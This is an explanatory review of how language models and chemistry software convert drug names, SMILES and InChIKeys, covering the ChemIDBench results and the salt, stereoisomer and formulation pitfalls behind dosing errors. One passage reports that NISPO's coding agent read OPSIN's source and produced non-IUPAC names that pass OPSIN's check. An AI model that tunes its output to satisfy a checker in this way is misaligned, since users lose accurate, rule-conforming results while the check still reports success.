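Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) write in *NISPO* that OPSIN's original publication reported a precision of 99.8% (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 98.7% to 99.2% (the share of all names that it converted correctly). These figures imply that OPSIN gave a wrong structure for about 0.2% of the names and no structure for about 0.6% to 1.1%. When it fails, it usually returns nothing, which is much safer than returning a valid string for another molecule.

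A parser like OPSIN can reject a name that describes an impossible structure, such as "propan-5-ol", since propane has only three carbons. But it will accept benzene-1,4-diol when the user wanted benzene-1,3-diol, because both names are valid. It also accepts some names that break the rules, such as those missing a final "e".

RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, can check whether a SMILES string is valid and rewrite it in a canonical form, which is the same for every valid string of a given molecule, such as the different strings for aspirin. A program can then compare two structures by comparing their canonical forms. Another toolkit may write a different canonical form, so both strings need to go through the same toolkit.

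Common names still have to be looked up, so a program can convert one only if someone has already stored the structure under that name. OPSIN's files include a list of traditional names that chemists keep using inside systematic ones, but it can't work out a drug's structure from a name that doesn't describe it, such as "quinine". Quinine's IUPAC name, by contrast, specifies two ring systems and how they are joined.

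The best-known programs for the reverse task, writing a name from a structure, are commercial. NISPO is a free alternative, and a language model wrote all of its code. Runcie and colleagues had a coding agent running GPT-5.5 improve the program over 40 days by testing the names it produced and fixing the failures. The finished program runs without a language model and takes about 10 milliseconds per molecule. In a test on 103 million PubChem molecules, OPSIN converted 98.1% of NISPO's names back into the original structure. The test set excluded salts, molecules with more than 50 non-hydrogen atoms, and molecules containing any element outside a set of ten.

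GPT-5 scored 43.5% when it wrote names directly. The two figures come from different molecules and different versions of the model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a language model is more useful for writing or running a converter than for doing the conversion itself.

The case for using software is even stronger with InChI, the standard description from which programs compute an InChIKey. In the 2026 tests of molecular notations, Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for 2,100 InChI strings. Only 36 of its answers were valid. Of those, 30 described methane, and none described the right molecule.

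An agent that converts a name should also keep the original, because Saadi and Wang found that a model may be unable to give facts under one name that it can give under another.

### What a round trip can and can't catch

A round trip converts a name or structure into another notation and back again, then checks whether the same substance returns. Suppose a model has to name resorcinol from its SMILES string:

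1. The model reads `Oc1cccc(O)c1` and writes "benzene-1,4-diol", which is wrong.
2. OPSIN converts that name into a structure, hydroquinone.
3. RDKit puts the original string and the new structure into canonical form.
4. The two don't match, so the program rejects the name.

This check works because the original string was right and a separate program converted the result back. It can fail if either condition is missing.

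Suppose instead that a user asks for resorcinol by its common name, and the model recalls hydroquinone's string, `Oc1ccc(O)cc1`. Naming software correctly turns the string into benzene-1,4-diol, and OPSIN turns that back into the same string. The round trip succeeds even though the substance is wrong, because the check starts from the model's mistaken string and never uses the name "resorcinol".

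A check can also miss an error when one model converts in both directions. If *f* is the first conversion and *g* is the return, a round trip tests whether

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*

This can be true even when *f*(*x*) is wrong. A model that swaps the names "resorcinol" and "hydroquinone" will give hydroquinone's structure for "resorcinol", then call that structure "resorcinol" when converting back. The second mistake cancels the first, so the names match.

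Two separate programs can share a mistake too, especially if someone has adjusted one to satisfy the other. NISPO's coding agent aimed for names that OPSIN would accept, and it could read OPSIN's source code. Some of the names leave off a final "e" or use abbreviations that OPSIN can read but the IUPAC rules don't allow. These names passed the test, though another program or a chemist might reject them. If OPSIN misread some type of name, the agent could in principle have learned to write names with the same error. Runcie and colleagues warn against using NISPO where names must follow the IUPAC rules strictly.

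A failed round trip doesn't prove that a name is wrong, either. In the researchers' test, OPSIN converted 99.0% of the names listed in PubChem back to the original structure. The remaining 1% is about a million molecules, and in each case either the listed name or OPSIN could be at fault. A system should investigate a failure rather than let a language model keep rewriting the name until OPSIN accepts it.

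For a common name, the useful comparison is with a source independent of the model's answer. The agent can look up "resorcinol" in PubChem and compare the record's canonical SMILES with the model's. The lookup would return benzene-1,3-diol, which doesn't match the model's 1,4 version. The agent can then use the database structure, provided it searched for the name the user gave and opened the right record.

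## Giving a model two identifiers and catching a mismatch

An agent that has looked up a substance's structure can put both the name the user gave and a SMILES string in the model's next prompt. Saadi and Wang found that models often don't notice when the two disagree, so giving both may be less safe than it seems. The models they tested answered some questions from the name and others from the SMILES string, even when the two belonged to different drugs.

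### The ChemIDBench test

The researchers built the ChemIDBench benchmark, starting with 3,025 molecules that have approved medical uses in ChEMBL, a public database of drugs and similar compounds. They removed salts, mixtures and duplicates, along with drugs whose uses they couldn't score automatically. This left 896 drugs, each with a common name, an IUPAC name and a SMILES string.

They asked seven questions about each drug, using one identifier at a time. Two questions depend on knowing the drug, namely what its common name is and what condition it mainly treats. The other five are about its structure, such as whether it contains a benzene ring and how many nitrogen atoms it has. The seven open models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Two of them, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B and ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, have extra training in chemistry.

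An answer about a drug's use counted as correct only if it contained an accepted term from a medical vocabulary, and the researchers excluded terms that applied to more than 2% of the candidate drugs. Because the marking was this strict, the scores probably understate what the models know, but the same rules applied to all three identifiers.

| Question | Model | Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
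|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it treat? | ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| What does it treat? | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 43.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 71.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| What is its formula? | ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 7.7% | 56.8% | 43.5% |
| What is its formula? | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

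When the researchers replaced the common name with SMILES, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's accuracy on drug uses fell from 38.8% to 2.1%, while its accuracy on benzene rings rose from 76.7% to 94.6%. All seven models showed both changes.

In aspirin's SMILES, `O=C(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the six lower-case letters are the carbon atoms of the benzene ring, so a model can find the ring by reading the string. But the string doesn't show that aspirin relieves pain. A model learns that from text about the drug, where it usually appears as "aspirin".

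The results for molecular formulas fit this pattern less well. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B did much better when given a structure, but most of the other models did better with the common name. Those models may have memorized formulas printed beside drug names and been unable to count the atoms in a structure accurately.

### Why recognizing the molecule isn't enough

The models might have failed with SMILES because they didn't know which drugs the strings represented. To test this, Saadi and Wang asked them to choose the right name for each string from two options, three times, with the wrong name chosen separately each time. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B chose correctly all three times for 576 drugs. It could say what 42.7% of these drugs were used for when given the name, but only 4.0% when given SMILES. Some of the 576 were probably lucky guesses, since a model that always guessed would choose correctly all three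 times for one drug in eight.

In a stricter test, the model had to write a drug's common name from its SMILES without any options to choose from. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named 62 drugs. It gave the use of 25 of them when asked by name and two when asked by SMILES. The older ChemDFM model named 72 drugs and gave the use of 14 when asked by name and six when asked by SMILES. The general-purpose models in this comparison named seven drugs at most, so nearly all the evidence from the stricter test comes from two related chemistry models.

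Saadi and Wang describe a problem they call cross-identifier binding failure. The model can match a compound's SMILES string to its name and give a fact about the compound when given the name, but it can't give the same fact when given the SMILES string.

Similar failures occur outside chemistry when a question requires two steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models answered each step correctly but failed the combined question. Even when a model found the intermediate answer, its later layers often didn't use it. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed the combined question in up to 18% of cases despite answering both parts correctly. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B failed far more often, on at least 23 of the 25 drugs for which it could do both steps.

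The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to reply with only the condition, so the models couldn't write the drug's name first and then work from it. A separate experiment let six models do this, but it helped little because they named only 0.1% to 12.0% of the drugs correctly.

### Adding the correct name

Putting the correct name beside the SMILES string restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers tested this with six models and 2,955 questions about what drugs treat, which molecules they act on, how they work and which class they belong to. They measured how much of the gap between SMILES and the name this closed:

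share of gap closed = (SMILES with name − SMILES alone) ÷ (name alone − SMILES alone)

For ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, the result was:

(20.8 − 2.4) ÷ (24.4 − 2.4) = 0.836, or 83.6%

Across the six models, supplying the name closed 83.6% to 98.8% of the gap. The names came from the benchmark's records, so these figures are for a lookup that always finds the right drug.

Even with the name, the models answered only 14% to 27% of the questions correctly, because a name helps only if the model has learned the fact. All six models did slightly better with the name alone than with both identifiers. But adding SMILES to the name helped with questions about structure, raising Qwen2-72B-Instruct's accuracy on benzene rings from 71.1% to 85.7%.

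### When the name and structure disagree

For the conflict experiment, Saadi and Wang paired each drug's SMILES with the name of a drug that treats a different condition. They asked about identity, use and structure in separate prompts.

Suppose a prompt contains aspirin's SMILES but calls the drug metformin, which treats diabetes and has no benzene ring. A model that behaved like those in the experiment would probably answer one prompt by saying that the drug treats diabetes and another by saying that it contains a benzene ring, a combination that fits neither drug.

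When given a molecule's SMILES and the name of a different drug, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B repeated the wrong name in 85.5% of cases and gave the name that matched the SMILES in 1.0%. It gave the use of the drug named in the prompt 32.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% when it had only that drug's name. But its answers about benzene rings were correct for the SMILES molecule 95.3% of the time, about the same as with SMILES alone. The other five models in the experiment showed the same pattern.

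This doesn't prove that the models failed to detect the conflict. The prompt described the molecule as "known as" the wrong name and requested a short answer, which left the models little room to point it out. The researchers therefore also asked the models directly whether a name matched a SMILES string.

| Model | Right names accepted | Similar wrong names rejected | Very different wrong names rejected |
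|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 93.6% | 36.9% | 84.3% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 65.5% | 43.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.5% | 38.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.3% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 91.7% | 22.2% | 47.0% |

Here, a "similar" name belongs to a drug with a similar structure, whether or not the names look alike. A "very different" name belongs to a molecule with less than half or more than twice the number of non-hydrogen atoms. The study did not test look-alike spellings separately.

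The models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the similar wrong names, and the highest figure is misleading. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B rejected 43.1% of these names but also 34.5% of the right ones. To account for such false alarms, the researchers used a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *Z*(share of wrong names rejected) − *Z*(share of right names rejected)

*Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the model can't tell right names from wrong ones. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B scored 0.22 on similar names, while ChemDFM-v2.0-14B scored highest, at 1.19.

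Even that would make a poor safety check. Suppose a company has 10,000 records and 100 of them pair a SMILES string with the name of a similar drug. At the rates in the table, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B would flag about 37 of the wrong records and 634 correct ones. Someone would have to review 671 records to find those 37 errors, and the model would miss the other 63 errors.

Models also rely on the name when the other identifier is an arbitrary code. Saadi and Wang repeated part of the study on human proteins, with gene symbols as the names and UniProt accession numbers as the codes. None of the five models could name a gene from its accession number. When the researchers paired a number with the wrong gene symbol, four models repeated the wrong symbol 85% to 99% of the time. The fifth model, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, knew few of the gene symbols. CAS numbers and RxNorm codes are also arbitrary, so a wrong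 drug name might override them in the same way, though the study did not test this.

### Tracing the failure inside the model

To study what the drug's name contributes, the researchers used activation patching, as Mo and colleagues did with affixes. One layer at a time, they copied the model's activations at the prompt's last token from a run with the drug's name into a run with its SMILES, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct use.

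Patching at each model's best layer closed 76.4% to 138.4% of the gap between the two runs. Above 100%, the patched run gave the correct use a higher probability than the run with the name did. Copying numbers from a drug with a different use lowered the probability, so the effect depended on copying from the right drug.

This shows that the model can produce the fact once it has the internal state that the name creates. It's still unclear exactly what the SMILES run was missing, because the best layers were halfway through the model or later, and by then the copied numbers may have contained the drug's use as well as its identity.

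In another test, the researchers checked whether a model's internal representation of a drug's name was closest to its representation of the same drug's SMILES. Among 896 candidates, the six models matched only 0.7% to 2.8% of drugs this way. Matching IUPAC names with SMILES worked better in the two chemistry models, at 13.5% and 15.0%. Their extra training seems to have linked the two descriptions of structure without creating a comparable link to the common name.

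### Attempts to repair the link

Model editing changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact. Saadi and Wang used two editing methods to make a model link drugs' common names to false uses, then asked it about the same drugs by SMILES. One method, ROME, makes a targeted change to one layer, and the other trains part of a layer on the new fact.

After ROME edits to ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, the model gave the new use 22.1% of the time when the drug was identified by its SMILES string. But it also gave that use for unrelated drugs 19.8% of the time, so most of the apparent success was not specific to the edited drug. The edit reliably carried over to the right SMILES string in only two of the eight combinations of four models and two methods. The larger of those two effects was 13.0 percentage points, for ROME on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A developer who corrects a fact under a drug's name therefore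 can't assume that the correction also applies to its SMILES string.

The researchers' own method, Binding Self-Distillation, worked better. It trains a model to respond to SMILES alone as it would if it also had the name. Two copies of the model read the same unfinished sentence about a drug, such as one ending in "is known for". The teacher copy sees SMILES and the name, while the student copy sees only SMILES. Training adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the student, to minimize the difference between their predictions for the next token:

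KL(teacher's prediction ‖ student's prediction)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The training includes no correct answers, so the student can also copy the teacher's mistakes.

The researchers trained a separate adapter for each drug. They included only drugs whose use the model could already state when given the name, then tested the same four kinds of fact as before. The averages below are the number of facts answered correctly per drug.

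| Model | Drugs | SMILES before training | SMILES after training | SMILES with name, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 389 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 435 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The gains show that training can create the missing link, but one adapter per drug is hard to use in practice. A system has to know which drug a SMILES string represents before it can choose the adapter, and by then it could add the name to the prompt instead. The results in the table suggest that this would work better. The researchers haven't shown that the method extends to drugs not used in training, or reported whether it helps a model notice a wrong name.

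### Newer models may behave differently

Saadi and Wang did not test the most capable models available. Their largest model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, dates from 2024. A newer model that reasons before answering might work out the drug's name from its SMILES and then use the name to recall the fact. Runcie and colleagues found that reasoning models are already better at writing IUPAC names from SMILES, although Hu and colleagues found that converting common names to SMILES remains difficult.

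Some newer models can recall facts from SMILES alone. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models released between April 2025 and July 2026 the SMILES strings of molecules from 12 published datasets and asked for properties such as solubility in water. A model can estimate solubility from a structure, but usually not to the third digit of the published value. In one solubility dataset, Claude Opus 5 matched 62.1% of the scorable values to three digits, which strongly suggests that it had memorized them.

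The researchers tested all 264 combinations of model and dataset. They found significant signs of recall in 47 at the lowest reasoning settings and in 89 at a higher setting. Most of these involved a few widely copied datasets.

These results make it risky to apply the 2.1% figure to current systems, but they don't show that newer models have solved the binding problem. Public copies of these datasets often list the SMILES string beside the value, so a model could have learned the two together without connecting either to the drug's name. The study also did not test conflicting identifiers, so finding out how a current model handles them would require repeating the conflict experiment.

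### Letting software compare the identifiers

A second identifier protects against a mix-up only if software compares it with the first. Suppose an order says "prednisone" but includes the SMILES string for prednisolone. A model may accept the pair because the drugs are similar. A program can instead look up the stored structure for prednisone, compute InChIKeys for both structures, and stop the order because the keys differ.

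The two identifiers must come from separate sources. If an agent misreads "prednisolone" as "prednisone" and then looks up the SMILES string for prednisone, the name and structure will match, but the drug will be wrong. A structure that the customer supplied with the order would reveal the mistake.

The program should also compare the whole InChIKey. When Saadi and Wang built ChemIDBench, they checked PubChem's records against ChEMBL's structures using only the key's first block, which encodes how the atoms are connected but not how they are arranged in space. With that check, two stereoisomers can pass as the same drug.

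## Choosing the right salt, hydrate, stereoisomer or formulation

Comparing whole InChIKeys also distinguishes the antidepressants citalopram and escitalopram, which have the same atoms connected in the same way. But it can't distinguish the antifungal drug conventional amphotericin B from the liposomal version, which carries the same molecule in tiny fat bubbles. Mixing them up can kill a patient, because a normal dose of the liposomal product is a dangerous overdose of the conventional one.

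The task determines how precisely an agent has to identify a substance. The name "metoprolol" is enough to answer a question about what the drug treats, but a pharmacist filling an order for it also needs to know which salt and type of tablet the doctor wants.

### Salts and hydrates

Manufacturers often turn a drug into a salt because the salt dissolves better or makes a more stable tablet. The added ions have weight, so a given weight of the salt contains less of the drug:

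mass of parent = mass of salt × (*n* × molar mass of parent) ÷ molar mass of salt

Here *n* is the number of parent molecules in each unit of the salt. For the epilepsy drug phenytoin and its sodium salt, *n* is 1:

100 mg × 252.3 ÷ 274.3 = 92 mg

In the United States, phenytoin capsules contain the sodium salt, while the chewable tablets and the oral liquid contain phenytoin itself. A patient who switches from capsules to the liquid at the same dose in milligrams therefore gets about 9% more phenytoin.

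For many drugs, 9% would hardly matter. It matters for phenytoin because the body can break down only a limited amount each day. A standard formula gives the concentration that builds up in the blood:

*C* = *K*m × *R* ÷ (*V*max − *R*)

*R* is the daily dose, *V*max is the most the body can break down in a day, and *K*m is the concentration at which breakdown runs at half its maximum rate. Typical values for a 70 kg adult are 490 mg a day for *V*max and 4 mg per liter for *K*m. Four 100 mg capsules a day supply 368 mg of phenytoin, which gives a concentration of 12.1 mg per liter. A daily dose of 400 mg of phenytoin itself gives 17.8 mg per liter. This dose is 9% higher, but the concentration is 47% higher and near the top of the usual target range of 10 to 20 mg per liter.

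A hydrate is a solid with water molecules built into its crystals. Copper sulfate, a common laboratory reagent, comes as a pale anhydrous powder and as blue crystals of the pentahydrate, which holds five water molecules for each unit of copper sulfate. Once dissolved, they give the same solution, so a recipe may just say "copper sulfate". To make 100 mL of a 0.1 M solution, a chemist needs 0.01 moles:

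anhydrous: 0.01 mol × 159.6 g/mol = 1.60 g

pentahydrate: 0.01 mol × 249.7 g/mol = 2.50 g

Suppose a model assumes the anhydrous powder and answers 1.60 g, but the bottle on the shelf holds the pentahydrate. The result is:

1.60 g ÷ 249.7 g/mol ÷ 0.1 L = 0.064 M

The solution is 36% too weak. In the opposite mistake, 2.50 g of the anhydrous powder gives 0.157 M, which is 57% too strong. The model's arithmetic was correct for the substance it assumed. The chemist is unlikely to notice either error by eye because all three solutions are blue.

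### Stereoisomers

Some molecules exist in two mirror-image versions, called enantiomers. This usually happens when a carbon atom has four different groups attached, which makes it a stereocenter. Enantiomers have the same formula and bonds, but they can fit a protein in the body very differently. Chemists label the arrangement at each stereocenter R or S.

Citalopram is an equal mixture of the R and S enantiomers, so a 20 mg tablet contains 10 mg of the S enantiomer. Escitalopram is the S enantiomer alone. Because the S enantiomer produces nearly all of the antidepressant effect, doctors prescribe escitalopram at about half the citalopram dose. An agent that replaced 40 mg of citalopram, the usual maximum, with 40 mg of escitalopram would order twice the usual maximum of escitalopram.

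### Formulations

Metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate are salts of the same heart drug, but their tablets differ mainly in how fast they release it. US tartrate tablets release the drug at once, and patients usually take them at least twice a day. Succinate tablets release it slowly, so one a day is enough. Companies in some other countries also sell slow-release tartrate tablets, so an agent can't rely on the salt's name to tell how fast a tablet releases the drug.

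The salt arithmetic can also mislead here. A US succinate tablet labeled 50 mg contains 47.5 mg of metoprolol succinate, which the manufacturer chose to match 50 mg of the tartrate. Each unit of either salt contains two metoprolol molecules, so *n* is 2:

succinate: 47.5 mg × (2 × 267.4) ÷ 652.8 = 38.9 mg

tartrate: 50 mg × (2 × 267.4) ÷ 684.8 = 39.0 mg

The two tablets contain practically the same amount of metoprolol. An agent that assumed 50 mg of each salt and adjusted for the difference would introduce an error. Before converting a dose, it has to find out whether the labeled strength refers to the parent drug, the salt in the tablet or, as here, a different salt.

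Amphotericin B products all contain the same active molecule, but their doses differ. Doctors usually give 3 to 5 mg of the liposomal product per kilogram of body weight a day. The US label for the conventional product sets an absolute limit of 1.5 mg per kilogram a day, because an overdose can stop the heart. For a 70 kg patient, 350 mg is a normal daily dose of the liposomal product but more than three times the limit for the conventional one. A third product, amphotericin B lipid complex, has its own dosing, so "the lipid one" could mean either of two products.

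### How identifiers record the form

| Substance | CAS number | InChIKey |
|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin | 57-41-0 | CXOFVDLJLONNDW-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Phenytoin sodium | 630-93-3 | FJPYVLNWWICYDW-UHFFFAOYSA-M |
| Copper sulfate, anhydrous | 7758-98-7 | ARUVKPQLZAKDPS-UHFFFAOYSA-L |
| Copper sulfate pentahydrate | 7758-99-8 | JZCCFEFSEZPSOG-UHFFFAOYSA-L |
| Citalopram | 59729-33-8 | WSEQXVZVJXJVFP-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
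| Escitalopram | 128196-01-0 | WSEQXVZVJXJVFP-FQEVSTJZSA-N |
| Metoprolol tartrate | 56392-17-7 | YGULWPYYGQCFMP-CEAXSRTFSA-N |
| Metoprolol succinate | 98418-47-4 | RGHAZVBIOOEVQX-UHFFFAOYSA-N |
| Amphotericin B, conventional or liposomal | 1397-89-3 | APKFDSVGJQXUKY-INPOYWNPSA-N |

Citalopram and escitalopram share the first block of the InChIKey (its first 14 letters) because that block leaves out how atoms are arranged in space. The block does reflect sodium and water, so it differs between phenytoin and phenytoin sodium, and between anhydrous and hydrated copper sulfate.

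The second block of an InChIKey encodes the arrangement in space, among other things. The letters UHFFFAOYSA mean that the structure specifies no arrangement. Software usually represents citalopram's mixture this way, but the same letters appear when someone has left the arrangement out. If a program drops the stereochemistry from an escitalopram record, the new InChIKey is the same as citalopram's, and nothing in it shows that information is missing.

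Two records with the same first block are therefore probably stereoisomers or the same substance. Drugs with different first blocks could still be two salts of one parent. To check, a program has to remove the added ions from both structures and compare what is left.

CAS numbers usually differ between forms, but they don't show how the forms are related. The numbers for anhydrous copper sulfate and its pentahydrate are nearly identical, and both pass the check-digit test, so a slip between them is hard to spot. The numbers for phenytoin and its sodium salt are not at all similar. Liposomal and conventional amphotericin B share a CAS number because it identifies the molecule rather than the product.

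RxNorm covers this last distinction because it describes medicines at several levels. An ingredient is the general substance, a precise ingredient is usually a particular salt, and a product also specifies the strength and dose form.

| RxNorm level | Phenytoin | Metoprolol |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | phenytoin | metoprolol |
| Precise ingredient | phenytoin sodium | metoprolol succinate |
| Product | phenytoin sodium 100 MG Extended Release Oral Capsule | 24 HR metoprolol succinate 50 MG Extended Release Oral Tablet |

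Citalopram and escitalopram are separate ingredients in RxNorm, even though their InChIKeys share a first block. The two metoprolol salts have the same ingredient but different first blocks. Matching records by ingredient therefore groups these drugs differently than matching by first block does.

### Reading left and right from a string

In SMILES, the only difference between escitalopram and citalopram can be a pair of `@` signs and the square brackets around them:

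escitalopram: `CN(C)CCC[C@@]1(C2=C(CO1)C=C(C=C2)C#N)C3=CC=C(C=C3)F`

citalopram: `CN(C)CCCC1(C2=C(CO1)C=C(C=C2)C#N)C3=CC=C(C=C3)F`

Replacing `@@` with `@` in the first string gives the R enantiomer. As with resorcinol and hydroquinone, neither a validity check nor a formula check can distinguish the two strings.

*MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of mistakes that models make when they describe a molecule from its SMILES. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the descriptions. Chemists found 1,193 errors in descriptions of 525 molecules, and 111 of the errors (9.3%) were about stereochemistry.

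One model described the string `C1CSS[C@H]1CCCCC(=O)O` as the R enantiomer of lipoic acid, a medicine for nerve damage in some countries. The string represents the S enantiomer. The R enantiomer is the one found in nature, so the model may have given the more familiar answer, but the study doesn't establish why it made the error.

The stereocenter in this string is the carbon in square brackets, which is bonded to a sulfur atom, a hydrogen atom, the rest of the ring and the long chain.

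1. The `@` means that, seen from the group written first (the sulfur), the other three run counterclockwise in the order the string gives them, which is hydrogen, ring carbon, chain.
2. The R or S label depends on a different order, set by the Cahn–Ingold–Prelog rules. As *Monroe* (2026) explains, a higher atomic number ranks first, and the next atoms along settle any tie. Sulfur therefore ranks first and hydrogen last. The ring carbon outranks the chain because that path reaches another sulfur sooner. With the hydrogen pointing away from the viewer, the path from sulfur to ring to chain runs counterclockwise, which makes the molecule S.

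The label depends on both the `@` sign and the order in which the string lists the groups. The string `S1SCC[C@@H]1CCCCC(=O)O` lists them in a different order, so it uses `@@` for the same S enantiomer. Wu and colleagues suggest that this dependence on order is why models that don't reason before answering have trouble with stereochemistry.

The 9.3% figure is a share of all errors, so it doesn't show how often models get stereochemistry wrong. The count also depends on how the chemists treated omissions. The study's definition of these errors includes some descriptions that leave out a configuration specified in the SMILES, but its annotation procedure doesn't count omitted stereochemistry as an error. For an agent, an omission can be as harmful as a mistake, because dropping the stereochemistry from "escitalopram" leaves "citalopram".

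Asking a second model to repair such errors didn't work well. Wu and colleagues gave models passages already marked as wrong and asked for corrections. The best model's corrections matched the chemists' meaning only 12.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. This figure covers all types of error, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Stereochemistry in newer tests

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure. The best, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5%, but that score covers much more than stereochemistry, since the questions ranged from counting atoms to designing molecules. The researchers also examined 300 answers to questions that no model had solved and found that stereochemistry was one of the areas where the reasoning failed. Some models took the R or S label directly from the `@` or `@@` in the SMILES string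 without applying the ranking rules.

Small models trained only to translate SMILES strings also learn handedness late. *From Syntax to Semantics* (2026) reports that, on one set of molecules, accuracy stalled near 50% during training and then jumped to about 90%. At that point, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the `@` symbols fell from about 1.7 to 1.1, where 2 means a coin toss between two symbols and 1 means certainty. The paper suggests that a model can place these symbols only after it has learned to use information from the whole molecule.

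In the most recent study, *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine current models drawings of 300 molecules and asked for the position of every atom in space. The models could write code and inspect what they had built. A separate program checked the atoms, the bonds, the arrangement at each stereocenter and the geometry around metal atoms. GPT-6 Astra got 76.0% of the molecules right and GPT-6 Luna 25.0%. Two thirds of the molecules contained a metal, which made the test much harder than one on ordinary drugs. The models averaged 67.1% on 70 complex natural products.

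In one failure, GPT-6.1 Sol got a single stereocenter wrong when building a natural product with six. Chemical drawings use bold and dashed bonds to show which groups point toward or away from the viewer. The model's program read these correctly at four stereocenters but missed two bold bonds. It then built all four possible arrangements of the remaining two stereocenters and kept the one with the lowest calculated energy. The molecule in the drawing had a slightly higher energy, so the final structure had the right bonds but one inverted stereocenter. Xu and colleagues advise checking every stereocenter against the drawing.

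An agent can also turn a correct reading into a wrong one. *RxnMiner* (2026) describes an agent that extracts reactions from figures in chemistry papers. In one case, its image-reading tool correctly identified a stereocenter as S, but a later step changed it to R. In another, the agent inverted one of nine stereocenters in a reaction product and made the same mistake in the compound it was made from. Comparing the two compounds would not have revealed the error, because both contained it.

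These tests used complicated molecules, but many approved drugs have one stereocenter or none. A current model with chemistry software would probably handle escitalopram's SMILES correctly. RDKit can assign the R and S labels, so an agent has little reason to work them out in text.

### Matching a drug to its formulations

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 to list from memory every strength and dose form sold in the United States for each of 290 drugs. They compared its answers with a professional drug reference. Its list was complete and correct for 138 drugs, or 47.6% (the abstract gives 49%).

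An answer counted as correct only if it had no omissions or additions, which is hard for a drug with many products. GPT-4o found about 83% of the 2,088 formulations in the reference, leaving out 358. It also listed 330 that don't exist, about one in six of the formulations it listed. Drugs with fewer than five formulations had an average of 0.79 errors each, while those with more than ten had 6.08.

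For an agent, the invented formulations are probably less dangerous than they seem, because a catalog search for a strength that doesn't exist should find nothing. A real formulation that doesn't fit the rest of the order is more likely to get through. In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked for a complete prescription for each. Six contained drug errors, and two of those involved the release type:

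| GPT-4o's order | Problem |
|---|---|
| Bupropion 150 mg twice a day | Fits the sustained-release tablet. The immediate-release drug has no 150 mg tablet, and patients take it three or four times a day. |
| Diltiazem 60 mg twice a day | Fits the 12-hour extended-release form. Patients take the immediate-release drug four times a day. |

Neither order specified a release type, and the pharmacists who reviewed them read both as immediate-release. The model may have selected the right product without specifying it in the order. If a pharmacy filled the diltiazem order with immediate-release tablets, the patient would get half the usual number of doses. GPT-4o is now an old model, and 38 drugs are too few for a reliable error rate. But a required field for the release type on the order form would prevent this omission with any model.

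People confuse formulations too, as the fluticasone mix-ups in the Chicago hospital system showed.

A brief literature search found no test of whether current models distinguish between a drug's different salts or hydrates. One reason may be that researchers routinely remove salts before building a test.

### How data cleaning removes the differences

Chemical databases record the same compound in different ways, so researchers standardize the structures before training or testing a model. *A Comparative Study of QSPR Methods on a Unique Multitask PAMPA dataset* (2026), which covers how well compounds pass through an artificial membrane, publishes its procedure. The program removes known salt-forming ions, keeps the most significant piece if several remain, deletes the stereochemistry and neutralizes any charge.

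Applied to the drugs in this section, these steps would have the following effect:

| Original record | Without added ions | Without stereochemistry as well |
|---|---|---|
| Phenytoin sodium | Phenytoin | Phenytoin |
| Metoprolol tartrate | Metoprolol | Metoprolol |
| Metoprolol succinate | Metoprolol | Metoprolol |
| Escitalopram oxalate | Escitalopram | Citalopram |
| Citalopram hydrobromide | Citalopram | Citalopram |

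Cleaning reduces five records to three. The cleaned data has the same string for citalopram and escitalopram, so a model trained on it can't learn from the structures how the two differ. If a test's reference answers were cleaned the same way, a model that gives one drug's structure for the other is marked correct.

Routines designed for drug molecules can cause worse errors with other substances. Given copper sulfate, a program that keeps only the largest piece and neutralizes its charge would discard the copper and any water and turn the sulfate into sulfuric acid.

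*Critical Mass* (2026) describes a method for keeping similar compounds from appearing in both the training and test sets, since a model could otherwise score well by remembering a near-copy. The method measures how much two structures differ and treats a difference of 10 or more as large. Tartrate alone adds 11, so unless the data is cleaned first, a drug could be in the training set and its tartrate salt in the test set because the method would count them as very different compounds.

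Many chemistry tests leave out salts, hydrates or stereochemistry. This suits a study of how a molecule's structure affects its properties, but not a test of whether a model can choose the right product. Bartmann and colleagues used only single-component structures, which excludes salts and hydrates. Saadi and Wang removed salts from ChemIDBench. Runcie and colleagues removed the stereochemistry from one set of molecules and the salts from another. A high score on any of these tests is therefore no evidence that a model can tell metoprolol tartrate from metoprolol succinate.

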